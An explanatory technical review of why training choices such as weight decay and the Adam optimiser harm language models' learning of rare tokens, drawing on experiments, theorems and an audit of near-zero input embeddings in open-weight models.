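A token-balanced loss depends on the tokeniser, because each tokeniser has its own list of types. Pinto and colleagues show "pilgr", a piece of "pilgrim", among the rare types in the film reviews. A larger vocabulary might contain "pilgrim" as a single token, and "pilgr" would then hardly ever occur on its own. Both vocabularies can encode the same text, but their balanced losses average over different types. Converting the losses to bits per byte does not make them comparable, because it only changes the unit.

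Comparing whole words, as Kim does, solves most of the problem, because the losses on a word's pieces add up to the loss on the word. If a model gives the three pieces of a word probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, the losses are 4.61, 0.69 and 0.11 nats, and the word's loss is 5.40. A model that stores the word as one token would have the same loss if it gave that token a probability of 0.0045. Developers can average the loss over each word's occurrences, and then over a fixed list of words, to get a word-balanced loss that they can compare across vocabularies.

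The comparison is slightly inexact because a model could also produce the same word from other pieces, and the sum leaves out the probability of those alternatives. Magnusson and colleagues cite tests in which the shortfall was typically below 0.5%. A word-level figure also makes the source of the damage harder to identify, since any of a word's pieces can raise its loss. Within a single training run the tokeniser stays the same, so the token-level measure is safe to use, and it links each loss to one output vector in the model's last layer.

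## What did the weight-decay experiment find?

In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto and colleagues trained language models on film reviews at several strengths of weight decay and reported both the average loss and the token-balanced loss. Stronger decay raised the balanced loss much more than the average loss. The experiment extends earlier work on image classification, where one setting can help most classes and harm a few.

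### The precursor in image classification

Regularisation aims to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay is one form. Another is data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of each image, such as random crops. Developers usually pick the regularisation strength that gives the best average accuracy on held-out images.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured each class's accuracy separately. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and averaged the results for each setting over 20 runs. As the random crops kept less of each picture, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%. Cropping also cut accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. The best average accuracy with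 one crop setting for all classes was 77.3%. Averaging each class's accuracy at its own best setting would give 79.4%.

Like cropping, weight decay helped some classes and harmed others. A small crop may leave out whatever identifies the object, but weight decay has no such link to the content of a picture. For 30.3% of the classes with ResNet-50, and for 17.1% and 78.8% with two other classifiers, the researchers could reject at 95% confidence the hypothesis that weight decay improved accuracy. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* that getting the best average accuracy can lower accuracy on individual ImageNet classes by as much as 20%.

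ImageNet's classes are of similar size, so rarity does not explain these losses, as it could in language, where the classes are token types.

### Models, text and settings

Pinto and colleagues trained four models: Apple's OpenELM with 270 million and 3 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. They used text from IMDB, a collection of film reviews normally used to train models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They discarded the labels and kept the 25,000 training reviews. A larger version added the collection's unlabelled reviews, for a total of 75,000. They built a vocabulary of 32,005 token types from the smaller set by byte-pair encoding.

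Every run lasted 10,000 steps with 64 sequences per step. The sequences had 128 tokens for the two smaller models and 64 for the two larger ones. The learning rate peaked at 0.00005, then fell along a cosine curve. Weight decay ranged from 0 to 2, and the researchers repeated each setting with the same five random seeds.

### The two losses side by side

The main comparison covers five strengths of weight decay. Each entry is the mean over seeds ± the standard deviation. Perplexity corresponds to the balanced loss, and accuracy is the share of top predictions that are correct, computed per token type.

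| Weight decay | Average loss (nats) | Token-balanced loss (nats) | Balanced perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.051 ± 0.000 | 0.066 ± 0.001 | 1.069 ± 0.003 | 98.798 ± 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 ± 0.000 | 0.070 ± 0.001 | 1.073 ± 0.003 | 98.781 ± 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 ± 0.000 | 0.078 ± 0.001 | 1.081 ± 0.003 | 98.778 ± 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 ± 0.000 | 0.090 ± 0.002 | 1.095 ± 0.003 | 98.759 ± 0.028 |
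| 1.0 | 0.068 ± 0.001 | 0.163 ± 0.004 | 1.177 ± 0.003 | 98.714 ± 0.029 |

Raising weight decay from 0 to 1.0 increases the average loss by 0.017 nats and the balanced loss by 0.097, nearly six times as much. Three-quarters of the rise in the balanced loss comes between the last two settings, 0.5 and 1.0. At 0.1, the usual setting in pretraining, the average loss is only 0.001 nats higher than with no decay, and the balanced loss is 0.004 higher.

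Pinto and colleagues write that the average loss "remains largely unchanged" as weight decay increases. This is fair up to a decay of 0.5, where the average loss is 10% higher than without decay and the balanced loss is 36% higher. At 1.0, the average is a third higher. A developer who compared the final figures would notice the rise, but one who looked only at the loss curves might not, because the loss of an untrained model with this vocabulary starts near 10.4 nats and a gap of 0.017 is too small to see on that scale.

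The average also rose at every step, so gains on common tokens did not cancel the damage. The average simply diluted it. A rough calculation shows by how much. In the paper's plot of token frequencies, about 85% of the types together make up only 5% of the text. Let a be the rise in loss on these types and b the rise on the other 15%, and suppose that all types within a group change equally. Then

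0.05 × a + 0.95 × b = 0.017

0.85 × a + 0.15 × b = 0.097

The solution is an increase in loss of about 0.112 nats for the rare types and 0.012 for the common ones. On this estimate, loss rose about nine times as much on the rare types, but they account for only a third of the rise in the average. The rest comes from the small increase on common types, which occur far more often.

The paper's text gives a different figure for the imbalance, that the top 0.01% of tokens cover 95% of the data. This cannot be right, because 0.01% of a 32,005-token vocabulary is three types, and the three most frequent in these reviews are "the" and two punctuation marks. The plot implies that covering 95% takes about 4,800 types. The reviews are still very unbalanced, and the error does not affect the measured losses.

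### Accuracy barely changed

Accuracy fell from 98.80% to 98.71%. The drop is larger than chance would explain with five seeds, but there are far too few newly wrong predictions to account for the 0.097-nat increase in balanced loss. To cause that increase on their own, each would need a loss of more than 100 nats.

Most of the rise must therefore come from predictions that were right at both settings or wrong at both. The most likely explanation is that the correct token usually remained the model's top prediction but with a lower probability. A balanced loss of 0.066 nats corresponds to a probability of 94% for the correct token, and 0.163 nats to 85%. On the training text, always picking the most probable token would give almost the same results at either setting, while sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities would produce more mistakes with the stronger decay.

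### Frequency bands and learning speed

To check which types were responsible, Pinto and colleagues compared their lowest frequency band, types that occur one to three times, with their highest. In all four models, loss on the lowest band rose markedly with weight decay, while loss on the highest hardly changed. The comparison is extreme because the top band has only three types, all easy to learn.

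At a decay of 1.0, the mean loss falls steadily from the rarest band to the most frequent, and accuracy rises. Results also vary more among rare types than among frequent ones. Tripling the text from 25,000 to 75,000 reviews did not remove this pattern.

The researchers recorded results for each token type every 100 steps and derived a learning speed between 0 and 1, although the paper gives no formula for it. The models learned frequent types faster at every strength of decay. Compared with weak decay, strong decay (1.0) slowed learning most for rare types, and the slowdown shrank as frequency increased. The weak setting is listed as 0 in the text and 0.1 in the caption, but the losses at these two values are so close that the discrepancy matters little.

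Loss on rare types also falls more slowly on new text. When Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model design, on Wikipedia articles, the losses of their frequency bands separated on validation text just as they had on training text. But their experiment compared optimisers, so it does not show what weight decay adds.

### The models had memorised the reviews

The experiment's main weakness is that it measured the language models only on their training text. A model processes 640,000 sequences in 10,000 steps. If each review supplies one sequence, the model processes each review about 26 times in the smaller collection and about 8.5 times in the larger one.

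The losses are consistent with memorisation. Language models usually have a loss of around 3 nats on new web text, and no model could predict 98.8% of the tokens in an unfamiliar review, because several continuations are nearly always possible. Even a model that had memorised all 25,000 reviews would have some loss at the start of each sequence, because many reviews would still match the text so far. Identifying the right review would add at most ln 25,000, or 10.1 nats, to the total loss per sequence on average. This is at most 0.08 nats for each of the 127 predictions, and somewhat less because the model is given the first token, which already narrows down the reviews. The average loss of 0.051 is close to what complete memorisation would give.

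For a token type that occurs once in the reviews, the training loss measures how well the model recalls one sentence. Weight decay weakened that recall, but the model did not necessarily become worse at using the same word in new text, and may even have improved. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared 1-billion-parameter next-token models with and without weight decay. Weight decay did not help in a single pass over 96 billion tokens, but when the model saw the same text 96 times, removing weight decay made the validation loss much worse. The film-review runs resemble the repeated-text case, but the paper did not separate its results by token frequency, so it does not show whether rare tokens also benefited.

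Pinto and colleagues report held-out results only for images, in an appendix. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and removed training images so that the largest class had 5,000 and the smallest 91. On test images, accuracy was lower for the rarer classes, and stronger weight decay widened the gap. With equal class sizes, strong decay reduced accuracy about evenly. This is good evidence that decay can harm rare classes on new data, but ten classes with a 55-fold difference in size are very different from a vocabulary in which thousands of types occur a handful of times each.

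### How strong is a weight decay of 1.0?

A decay of 1.0 is ten times the usual 0.1, but the amount it shrinks the parameters also depends on the learning rate. At the peak learning rate of 0.00005, it shrinks them by 0.005% per step. This is slightly less than the peak shrinkage in Kim's pretraining runs, which combined a decay of 0.1 with a much higher learning rate.

The effect of weight decay also depends on the number of steps. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) multiplies the shrinkage factors from every step of a run to get the "cumulative weight decay". If the learning rate falls to zero by the end, a parameter in the film-review runs that received no other updates would lose about 22% of its size at a decay of 1.0 and 2.5% at 0.1. Large pretraining runs last far longer. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun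 and colleagues (2026) examined OLMoE, an open model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens with a decay of 0.1. Over that run, cumulative weight decay would shrink a parameter that received no other updates by a factor of more than 100 billion.

The tiny changes at a weight decay of 0.1 in the film-review experiment therefore do not show that 0.1 is harmless in pretraining. The large change at 1.0 does not show that 0.1 is harmful there either, because a long run also gives each token type far more occurrences to learn from.

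### Evidence from larger runs

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment at pretraining scale, comparing balanced losses on held-out text for models that differ only in weight decay. The OLMoE results are some of the closest evidence. The researchers studied the model's input vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each token type when it enters the model. An input vector receives a gradient only when its token type occurs in the text, so between occurrences, weight decay shrinks it with no gradient to counteract this.

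In OLMoE, 251 input vectors had shrunk to almost nothing. None of the token types they represent occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text, while every type that did occur had a vector of ordinary size. In this model, even a modest number of occurrences was enough to prevent the collapse. This finding concerns the size of the vectors, not the loss, so types that are rare but present may still suffer milder harm.

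Modern training recipes also differ in which parameters they apply weight decay to. The loss that Pinto and colleagues define penalises all parameters. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) reports that the open model OLMo 2 applies decay to the output vectors and most other parameters, but not to the input vectors. In the paper's own small networks of the same design, decaying the input vectors too raised the pretraining loss by 0.04 to 0.06 nats. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), which covers models from 162 million to 3.4 billion parameters, applies no decay to the input or output vectors. Under that recipe, weight decay cannot harm a rare type by directly shrinking its vectors.

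### The case for weight decay

Pinto and colleagues call their result a "critical dilemma" because developers have good reasons to use weight decay, including a lower training loss. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text with little or no repetition, and the final training loss was lower with a decay of 0.1 or 0.3 than with none. Earlier work on a larger model had found an improvement of about 0.02 nats. But in the film-review runs, decay raised the average loss by up to 0.017 nats.

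The improvement came from weight decay keeping the parameters small, so that an update of a given size changes them by a larger proportion. D'Angelo and colleagues trained without weight decay, adjusted the learning rate to have the same effect, and reproduced the whole loss curve from training with decay. Less overfitting does not explain the improvement, because the gap between training loss and held-out loss was close to zero even without decay.

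That substitute worked only at full numerical precision. Developers usually train in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory and time by storing fewer digits. In this format, with a learning rate of 0.001 and longer sequences, every run without weight decay diverged late in training, meaning its loss rose sharply and did not recover. Runs with weight decay stayed stable. A lower learning rate also prevented the failure but slowed training.

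Weight decay can also make a model easier to train further. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* tested models of up to 4 billion parameters on twelve tasks after fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of each task. On the reasoning tasks, a decay of 1.0 gave the best results in the four groups of models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 was best in the group trained on 140.

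The conflict with pretraining loss is clearest in this last group. Held-out loss rose from 2.609 nats with a decay of 0.1 to 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, yet both models with stronger decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The paper offers several possible reasons, including that stronger decay reduced overfitting and made information in the model's internal representations easier to extract. *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also found that weight decay improved scores on downstream tasks.

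Weight decay does not always help, since the 1-billion-parameter models in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* converged faster without it when they saw each text once. The fine-tuning study scored whole answers on common benchmarks, so a model could do well on it and still have become worse at rare names or technical terms. A developer who lowered weight decay to protect rare tokens would give up measured gains in stability and later training to avoid a harm that nobody has yet measured on held-out text.

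## Why do training choices harm rare tokens first?

Training pushes a token type's score up only where that type is the correct next token. At each prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of type v is p_v − 1 if v is correct and p_v otherwise, where p_v is the probability the model gave v. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so each occurrence of v pushes its score up strongly, and every other position pushes it down slightly. A type that occurs once in a million tokens gets one large upward push for every 999,999 small downward ones.

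If the optimiser only adds up these pushes, they balance when the model's average probability for the type equals its frequency. Weight decay interferes with this balance because it keeps shrinking the parameters during the many steps in which a rare type does not occur, and Adam interferes because it rescales each push according to the size of recent ones.

### A frequency threshold in a simplified problem

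To explain their film-review results, Pinto and colleagues turn to a theorem by Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*. The theorem concerns a simplified classifier that consists only of the last layer of a network. Each training example i has a list of numbers h_i, which training can set freely, and each class k has an output vector w_k. Training minimises

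average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2) Σ_k |w_k|² + (λ_H/2) Σ_i |h_i|²

The two added terms are penalties that grow with the size of the vectors, and λ_W and λ_H set their strength. In a language model, a class is a token type, and an example is a context and its correct next token.

Dang and colleagues proved what the best possible solution looks like. With N examples and K classes, a class with n_k examples collapses if

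n_k ≤ N² × λ_W × λ_H × K/(K − 1)

All examples of a collapsed class have h = 0, so the classifier gives every class the same probability for them. The output vectors of all collapsed classes are also identical. Pinto and colleagues print the last factor as (V − 1)/V instead of V/(V − 1), but with their 32,005 token types both versions are within 0.004% of 1.

If both penalties have the same strength λ, the threshold is about (λN)². With a million examples and a λ of 0.00001, λN is 10 and the threshold is 100 occurrences. Doubling λ raises the threshold to 400.

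The threshold comes from a trade-off between fit and penalty. Suppose training raises the score of type k by a small amount m in all of its n_k contexts, starting from equal probabilities. This lowers the average loss by about m × n_k/N, because each occurrence has a weight of 1/N. The score is the product of w_k and h, so training can raise it by lengthening either vector. The penalty is (λ_W/2)|w_k|² for the one output vector plus n_k × (λ_H/2)|h|² for the contexts, and the smallest total penalty that achieves the increase is m × √(n_k × λ_W × λ_H). The reduction in loss is proportional to n_k, but the penalty grows only with √n_k, so below the threshold the penalty for learning the type exceeds the reduction in loss.

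Types just above the threshold are still badly predicted. With a large vocabulary, the theorem implies that the correct type gets a probability of about 1 − √(threshold/n_k). For 50,000 types and a million examples, this gives:

| Occurrences of the type | Probability, threshold 100 | Probability, threshold 400 | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.00002 | 10.1 |
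| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Pinto and colleagues give a different formula for the loss. It must contain an error, because it gives negative values for types with more than four times the threshold count, and cross-entropy cannot be negative. The probabilities above still imply their conclusion that, among the types the classifier learns, stronger decay raises the loss fastest on the rare ones.

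The collapse in this example is so large that it would show clearly in the average loss. On a Zipf curve with 50,000 types and a million tokens, the type at rank 877 occurs 100 times. All less frequent types, which make up 35% of the text, would remain unlearned. Doubling the decay would move the cutoff to rank 219 and raise the average loss by about 1.3 nats. The average could hide the collapse only if the frequency threshold were low enough to affect just the few thousand rarest types.

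### Assumptions that real models break

The theorem is exact for the simplified problem, but language models differ from it in several ways.

- **Free features.** Training can choose a separate h for every example. In a real model, the same network computes h for every context, so similar contexts get similar values.
- **One answer per example.** With free features, the classifier can in principle fit every example perfectly. In text, the same context can have many continuations.
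- **Enough dimensions.** The theorem needs h to have at least as many entries as there are classes, so that every class can have its own perpendicular direction. GPT-2 Small has 768 entries for about 50,000 token types. Dang and colleagues leave the case with fewer dimensions than classes to future work.
- **Non-negative features.** All entries of h must be zero or positive, as they are after some common network layers. The final h of a language model can have entries of either sign.
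- **Penalties in the loss.** Developers of language models usually shrink the parameters directly at each step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, and they do not penalise h at all.

Because of this last difference, a training recipe's weight decay cannot serve as λ in the formula. A λ of 0.1 with a million examples would give a threshold of ten billion occurrences, so the classifier would learn nothing.

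The published tests do not settle whether the threshold holds in real networks. Dang and colleagues trained image classifiers on unbalanced selections from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In both, the vectors moved towards the predicted arrangement. But for selections of 30,000 images and the penalties used, the formula gives a threshold of at most 10 images per class. The smallest classes had 1,000 images in the CIFAR-10 selection and 100 in the CIFAR-100 selection, so no class was near collapse.

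The theorem describes the best possible solution to a simplified problem. Pinto and colleagues argue that it therefore rules out poor training as the cause of their results, but this holds only for that problem. For a language model, the theorem offers a plausible reason why decay should hurt rare types more, and the film-review measurements are consistent with it, but it cannot predict how rare a type must be before decay harms it.

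For classes that do not collapse, the theorem also implies that a more frequent class never has a shorter output vector than a rarer one. If there are just two levels of frequency, the vectors of the rare classes also point in more similar directions than those of the common classes, which makes the rare classes harder to tell apart.

### Input vectors of tokens that never occur

A token type that never occurs in the training text is the extreme case. Its output vector still gets a small gradient at every prediction, because the softmax covers the whole vocabulary. But if the model stores input and output vectors in separate tables, the token's input vector gets no gradient, and any weight decay on the input table shrinks it towards zero.

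Liu and colleagues found 251 collapsed vectors in OLMoE. Of these, 250 had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths, which is what cumulative weight decay would produce given that run's learning rates and number of steps. Ordinary input vectors in the same model had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60.

In November 2026 the same researchers published an audit of 291 repositories of open-weight language models. They looked for input vectors shorter than one millionth and counted only tokens that the tokeniser can produce from text.

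| Design | Repositories | With near-zero input vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One shared table | 101 | 0 |
| Separate tables, Transformer | 152 | 47 (31%) |
| Separate tables, gated or hybrid model | 38 | 20 (53%) |

Sharing one table between input and output protects token types unseen in training, because updates from the output side also change their input vectors. The percentages describe the repositories in the audit, which are not 190 independent tests of separate tables because a fine-tuned model inherits the near-zero vectors of the model it started from.

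Many of the affected tokens are useful. They include pieces of Telugu and Basque words in Nvidia's Nemotron models, Mongolian words in Falcon-H1, and markers that separate chat turns in Kimi-Linear.

Neither the average loss nor the token-balanced loss can reveal these vectors during pretraining, because the tokens do not occur in the training text. Even if the missing tokens were added to a held-out text, the loss on predicting them might not reveal the vectors. Among 979 near-zero tokens that Liu and colleagues sampled, 92% had output vectors of ordinary size, at least 0.3 times the median length. Problems begin when such a token appears as context in later training.

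### Stalled training in gated models

In a Transformer, attention lets each position read directly from earlier ones. Gated models such as Mamba and xLSTM keep a running summary of the earlier text, so they need less compute to process long texts. The current token controls how much of the summary the model reads. Hybrid models combine gated layers with attention.

If the current token's input vector is almost zero, a typical gated layer reads almost nothing from the summary, so the vector is still almost zero when it reaches the next layer. Each layer also rescales its input to a standard size, with a floor on the divisor to prevent division by zero. For a near-zero vector, this rescaling can multiply the gradient by up to 1,000 as it passes back through the layer. Over many layers, the gradient on the input vector can grow by more than 30 orders of magnitude.

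Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by opening only the first layer's gate in Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a 4-billion-parameter hybrid model. The largest gradient for the same near-zero token fell from 2.1 × 10³⁵ to 6.7.

The huge gradient can cancel a whole training step through gradient clipping, a safeguard against oversized updates. Clipping adds up the squares of all gradients to find their combined length, and scales every gradient down if that length is too large. Common software does this with 32-bit numbers, in which the square of anything above 1.84 × 10¹⁹ becomes infinity. The combined length is then infinite too, and dividing by it sets every gradient to zero.

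The program does not report an error. Weight decay and momentum from earlier batches still move the parameters a little, but the model learns nothing from the current batch. The near-zero vector gets no useful update either, so the token can cause the same failure when it next appears.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect by continuing Nemotron's pretraining on Telugu text for 1,000 steps. The 62 affected vocabulary entries made up about 32 of every million tokens in the text. They appeared in 22.5% of batches, and 19.8% of all steps lost their gradients. When they clipped the input table separately from the other parameters, no step lost its gradients, and perplexity on a held-out test set, averaged over three seeds, was 13.04 instead of 13.44.

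This damage raises the average loss by only 0.03 nats, which is hard to notice without a second run for comparison. The recorded gradient norm is a much clearer sign, because it is infinite on every failed step. Each failed step also discards what the model could have learned from thousands of ordinary tokens, so the harm extends far beyond the rare ones.

The failure depends on the training text. In samples of 8,000 documents each from English web pages, code and mathematics, no document contained a near-zero token. A developer is much more likely to encounter a near-zero token when adapting a model to a less common language or a new chat format.

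Ordinary Transformers mostly avoid this failure, although 47 of those in the audit had near-zero input vectors. Their first attention layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, whose vectors have normal size, so the near-zero token has a vector of normal size from the next layer on. The exception is a near-zero token at the start of a text, which has no earlier tokens to take information from unless the developer puts a beginning-of-text marker in front of it.

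Developers can prevent the shrinkage by exempting the input table from weight decay, as the OLMo 2 recipe does. In the small networks of Nakatsuka and Kubo, however, this made a new vocabulary slower to learn. An exempt table keeps growing during pretraining, so an update of a fixed size changes it proportionally less. Nakatsuka and Kubo replaced the tables of their networks and trained the new ones for 300 steps with the rest of the network frozen. A learning rate not adjusted for the table's growth raised the loss by 0.14 to 0.23 nats in networks with exempt tables, but by at most 0.02 nats in networks with decayed ones. Scaling the learning rate to the size of the table removes this increase.

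### Why gradient descent learns rare words slowly

Rare types can also fall behind without weight decay. Kunstner and colleagues compared gradient descent with Adam by training GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103). They measured the loss in ten frequency groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Adam reduced the loss in all ten groups, while gradient descent reduced it on common words but made little or no progress on rare ones. After 15,000 steps of gradient descent, the loss on the rarest group was still higher than at the start of training.

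The loss on a rare token can end up above its starting point because an untrained model gives all token types roughly equal probability. If training first teaches the model which words are common, the probability those words gain has to come from the rest of the vocabulary.

The researchers explain the slow progress with a toy problem in which each type has its own parameter and its own error. The average loss weights each type by its frequency, so the gradient on a rare type's parameter is small. Raising the learning rate does not help, because the most frequent type becomes unstable first. If frequencies follow a Zipf curve, each step at the highest stable learning rate removes 1/k of the remaining error of the type at rank k. The most common type therefore loses all its error in one step, while the type at rank 10,000 needs about 7,000 steps to halve its error.

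They also proved a version of this result for cross-entropy loss, in a setting where each class has a distinct input and training proceeds in very small steps. Under gradient descent, the loss of a class with frequency π after training time t is proportional to 1/(πt), so a class that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam, moves every parameter by the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient. It reduces the loss of every class exponentially at the same rate.

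Kunstner and colleagues also found the gap between common and rare classes when they used the entire training set for every step, which rules out the explanation that rare words are missing from most batches. The gap appeared even when they trained only the last layer of a small Transformer.

But imbalance alone is not enough to slow gradient descent. In a linear model with nearly perpendicular inputs, gradient descent learned rare and common classes equally fast. In a Transformer, the representations of different contexts overlap, so an update for one context affects the others. Gradient descent also eventually caught up on a small linear problem, where the loss on the rarest classes first dropped below its starting value after about 1,000 steps.

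The average loss shows this kind of harm because the slow groups together make up much of the text. Gradient descent's overall loss curve was visibly worse than Adam's. The evidence is fairly strong, consisting of a theorem for a toy problem and a full training run of a small language model that shows the same pattern on validation text. Since developers already train language models with Adam, the result mainly explains what they would lose by switching to plain gradient descent.

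### The resting point of Adam

Adam learns rare words faster but can settle on too low a probability for them, according to Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. The cause is Adam's divisor, a running average of recent gradient sizes (more exactly, the square root of the average of their squares). For a rare token, it rises and falls in a cycle:

1. The token occurs, and its score gets a large upward push. The running average immediately jumps, so Adam divides this push by a large number.
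2. The token is absent for many steps, and its score gets a small downward push at each one.
3. The running average gradually forgets the large gradient. Adam divides the later downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers, which makes them count for more.

When a token's probability is correct, the raw pushes cancel over a full cycle, but the rescaled pushes have a net downward effect. The probability therefore falls until the upward and downward pushes balance at a lower level.

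The size of the bias depends on how long the token stays away compared with how long the running average remembers. A setting called β₂ controls this memory, which lasts about 1/(1 − β₂) steps: 20 steps at 0.95 and 1,000 steps at 0.999. Kar defines kappa as the mean number of steps between occurrences divided by the length of the memory. For a rare token with frequency q and batches of B tokens,

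κ = (1 − β₂) / (q × B)

If the token occurs at regular intervals, its probability settles at its true frequency multiplied by

κ / (2 × (e^(κ/2) − 1))

This formula is the limit for long intervals, and it gives the following values:

| κ | Predicted probability ÷ true frequency | Extra loss at each occurrence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.50 |
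| 10 | 0.03 | 3.38 |

Lowering the learning rate does not remove the bias, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps by the same factor. Gradient descent does not have this bias. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, also avoids it because it divides by the largest running average so far, which does not shrink between a token's occurrences.

The predicted bias depends heavily on batch size. On the Zipf curve of 50,000 types, with β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ is above 1 for every type beyond rank 7,200. These types make up 86% of the vocabulary and 17% of the text. With batches of 4 million tokens, κ is about 0.007 even for the rarest type, and the predicted bias is negligible. Kar therefore expects the problem mainly in fine-tuning and other small-batch training, and in large pretraining runs only for extremely rare tokens.

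### Tests in small models

The theorem covers RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. It applies to a single number, a constant added to one token's score, and assumes that the token occurs at exact intervals. Kar relaxed these assumptions in simulations.

With regular intervals, the simulated log-probability was within 0.009 nats of the theory, and Adam's momentum made a difference of at most 0.06. Random intervals had a much larger effect. The formula was still roughly right for κ below 1, but it greatly understated the bias for κ of 2 or more, because some gaps are far longer than average and the downward push grows more than proportionally with the length of the gap.

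A test with 5,000 tokens and no context gave similar results. Training started from the correct probabilities, so any systematic drift came from the optimiser. At κ near 5, RMSProp with a β₂ of 0.99 reduced tokens' probabilities to about 3% of their true frequency, while the formula predicted 22%. For κ between about 0.2 and 1, tokens got slightly too much probability. The formula therefore correctly predicts that rare enough tokens lose probability, but its numbers are reliable only when tokens appear at regular intervals or κ is small.

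Kar also trained a small language model on an artificial language with 2,048 tokens and known probabilities. Here, "rare" tokens are those expected to occur less than once in 20 batches. A perfect optimiser would make their average predicted probability equal to their frequency.

| Optimiser | Rare tokens' probability as a share of frequency | Test loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 80% | 3.467 |
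| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | 87% | 3.500 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | 94% | 3.537 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 7% | 3.603 |

Gradient descent falls 20% short because its training is unfinished, so differences of that size mean little. Adam's drop to 7% is far larger, and giving Adam a longer memory almost eliminates the drop.

The average loss with the biased setting is 0.14 nats higher than with gradient descent. Only part of that gap can come from rare tokens. Adam with a β₂ of 0.999 has almost no bias, yet its loss is still 0.07 nats higher than gradient descent's, so something else must account for about half of the gap. A developer with only a single loss curve could not see either part.

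The evidence for this bias is a theorem about one number and simulations small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large language models.

### Fast learning and a biased resting point

The two findings about Adam are compatible because one is about how fast the model learns and the other is about where learning stops. Adam can quickly raise a rare word's probability from far too low to nearly right, then keep it somewhat below the word's true frequency.

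The theorems also describe different prediction problems. In the one by Kunstner and colleagues, each class has its own input, so the correct answer for a given input is always the same and should have a probability of 1. Training only ever pushes that answer's score up, and no bias can develop. Kar's theorem leaves out context, so training pushes the same score up when the token occurs and down when it does not. Real text mixes both cases, since some contexts almost determine the next word and others leave many options open.

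Sign descent learns all classes equally fast in the first setting, but in the second it keeps lowering the score of any token that appears in fewer than half of the batches. Each batch without the token lowers its score by a full step, however small its probability already is, and the token appears too rarely to make up for this. Adam can settle because its divisor depends on the size of past gradients.

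Training time probably explains why gradient descent did badly on Wikipedia and well on the artificial language. Kar's model went through a small data set about ten times, which gave gradient descent time to catch up on rare tokens. GPT-2 Small's task was much harder, and gradient descent had not caught up after 15,000 steps.

### Muon and rare facts

Adam learns rare data better than gradient descent does, but Muon, an optimiser from 2024, learned rare facts more evenly than Adam in the experiments reported in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

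Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a collection of separate numbers. Each update to the matrix is a sum of independent directions with their own strengths, and Muon keeps the directions but makes the strengths equal. If a layer stores facts as associations, such as a person's name with a birthday, frequent facts dominate the gradient and rare facts contribute only weak directions. Equal strengths let the model learn both at a similar rate.

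The researchers tested this with a language model of 160 million parameters and questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few people appeared in the training text very often and most appeared rarely. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most frequent people whether it was trained with Muon, Adam or gradient descent. On the rare ones, it learned fastest and most evenly with Muon, followed by Adam, and did poorly with gradient descent.

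A theorem for a one-layer memory gives the same ranking in its worst case. It assumes that the facts have mutually perpendicular representations and only two levels of frequency. When a memory trained with Muon has learned its best-known fact almost perfectly, it gives its least-known fact nearly the same probability. With gradient descent, the least-known fact's probability approaches zero as the number of facts grows. Adam can do as well as Muon or almost as badly as gradient descent, depending on how the facts are represented. But the proof replaces Adam with sign descent, so it leaves out the running averages that cause the bias Kar describes.

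Muon's advantage also appears in the average loss. After 10,000 steps on web text, one version of the 160-million-parameter model had a validation loss of 3.57 nats with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the part of attention that carries information between positions achieved about 94% of this improvement, with a loss of 3.59. Earlier research had identified these as the parts of a Transformer that store facts. But Wang and colleagues did not separate the web-text loss by frequency, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rare material.

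A rare fact may consist entirely of common token types. For example, a person may appear only once in the training text, but their birthday may contain only common tokens, such as the name of a month. A model can therefore learn such facts better without lowering its token-balanced loss much.

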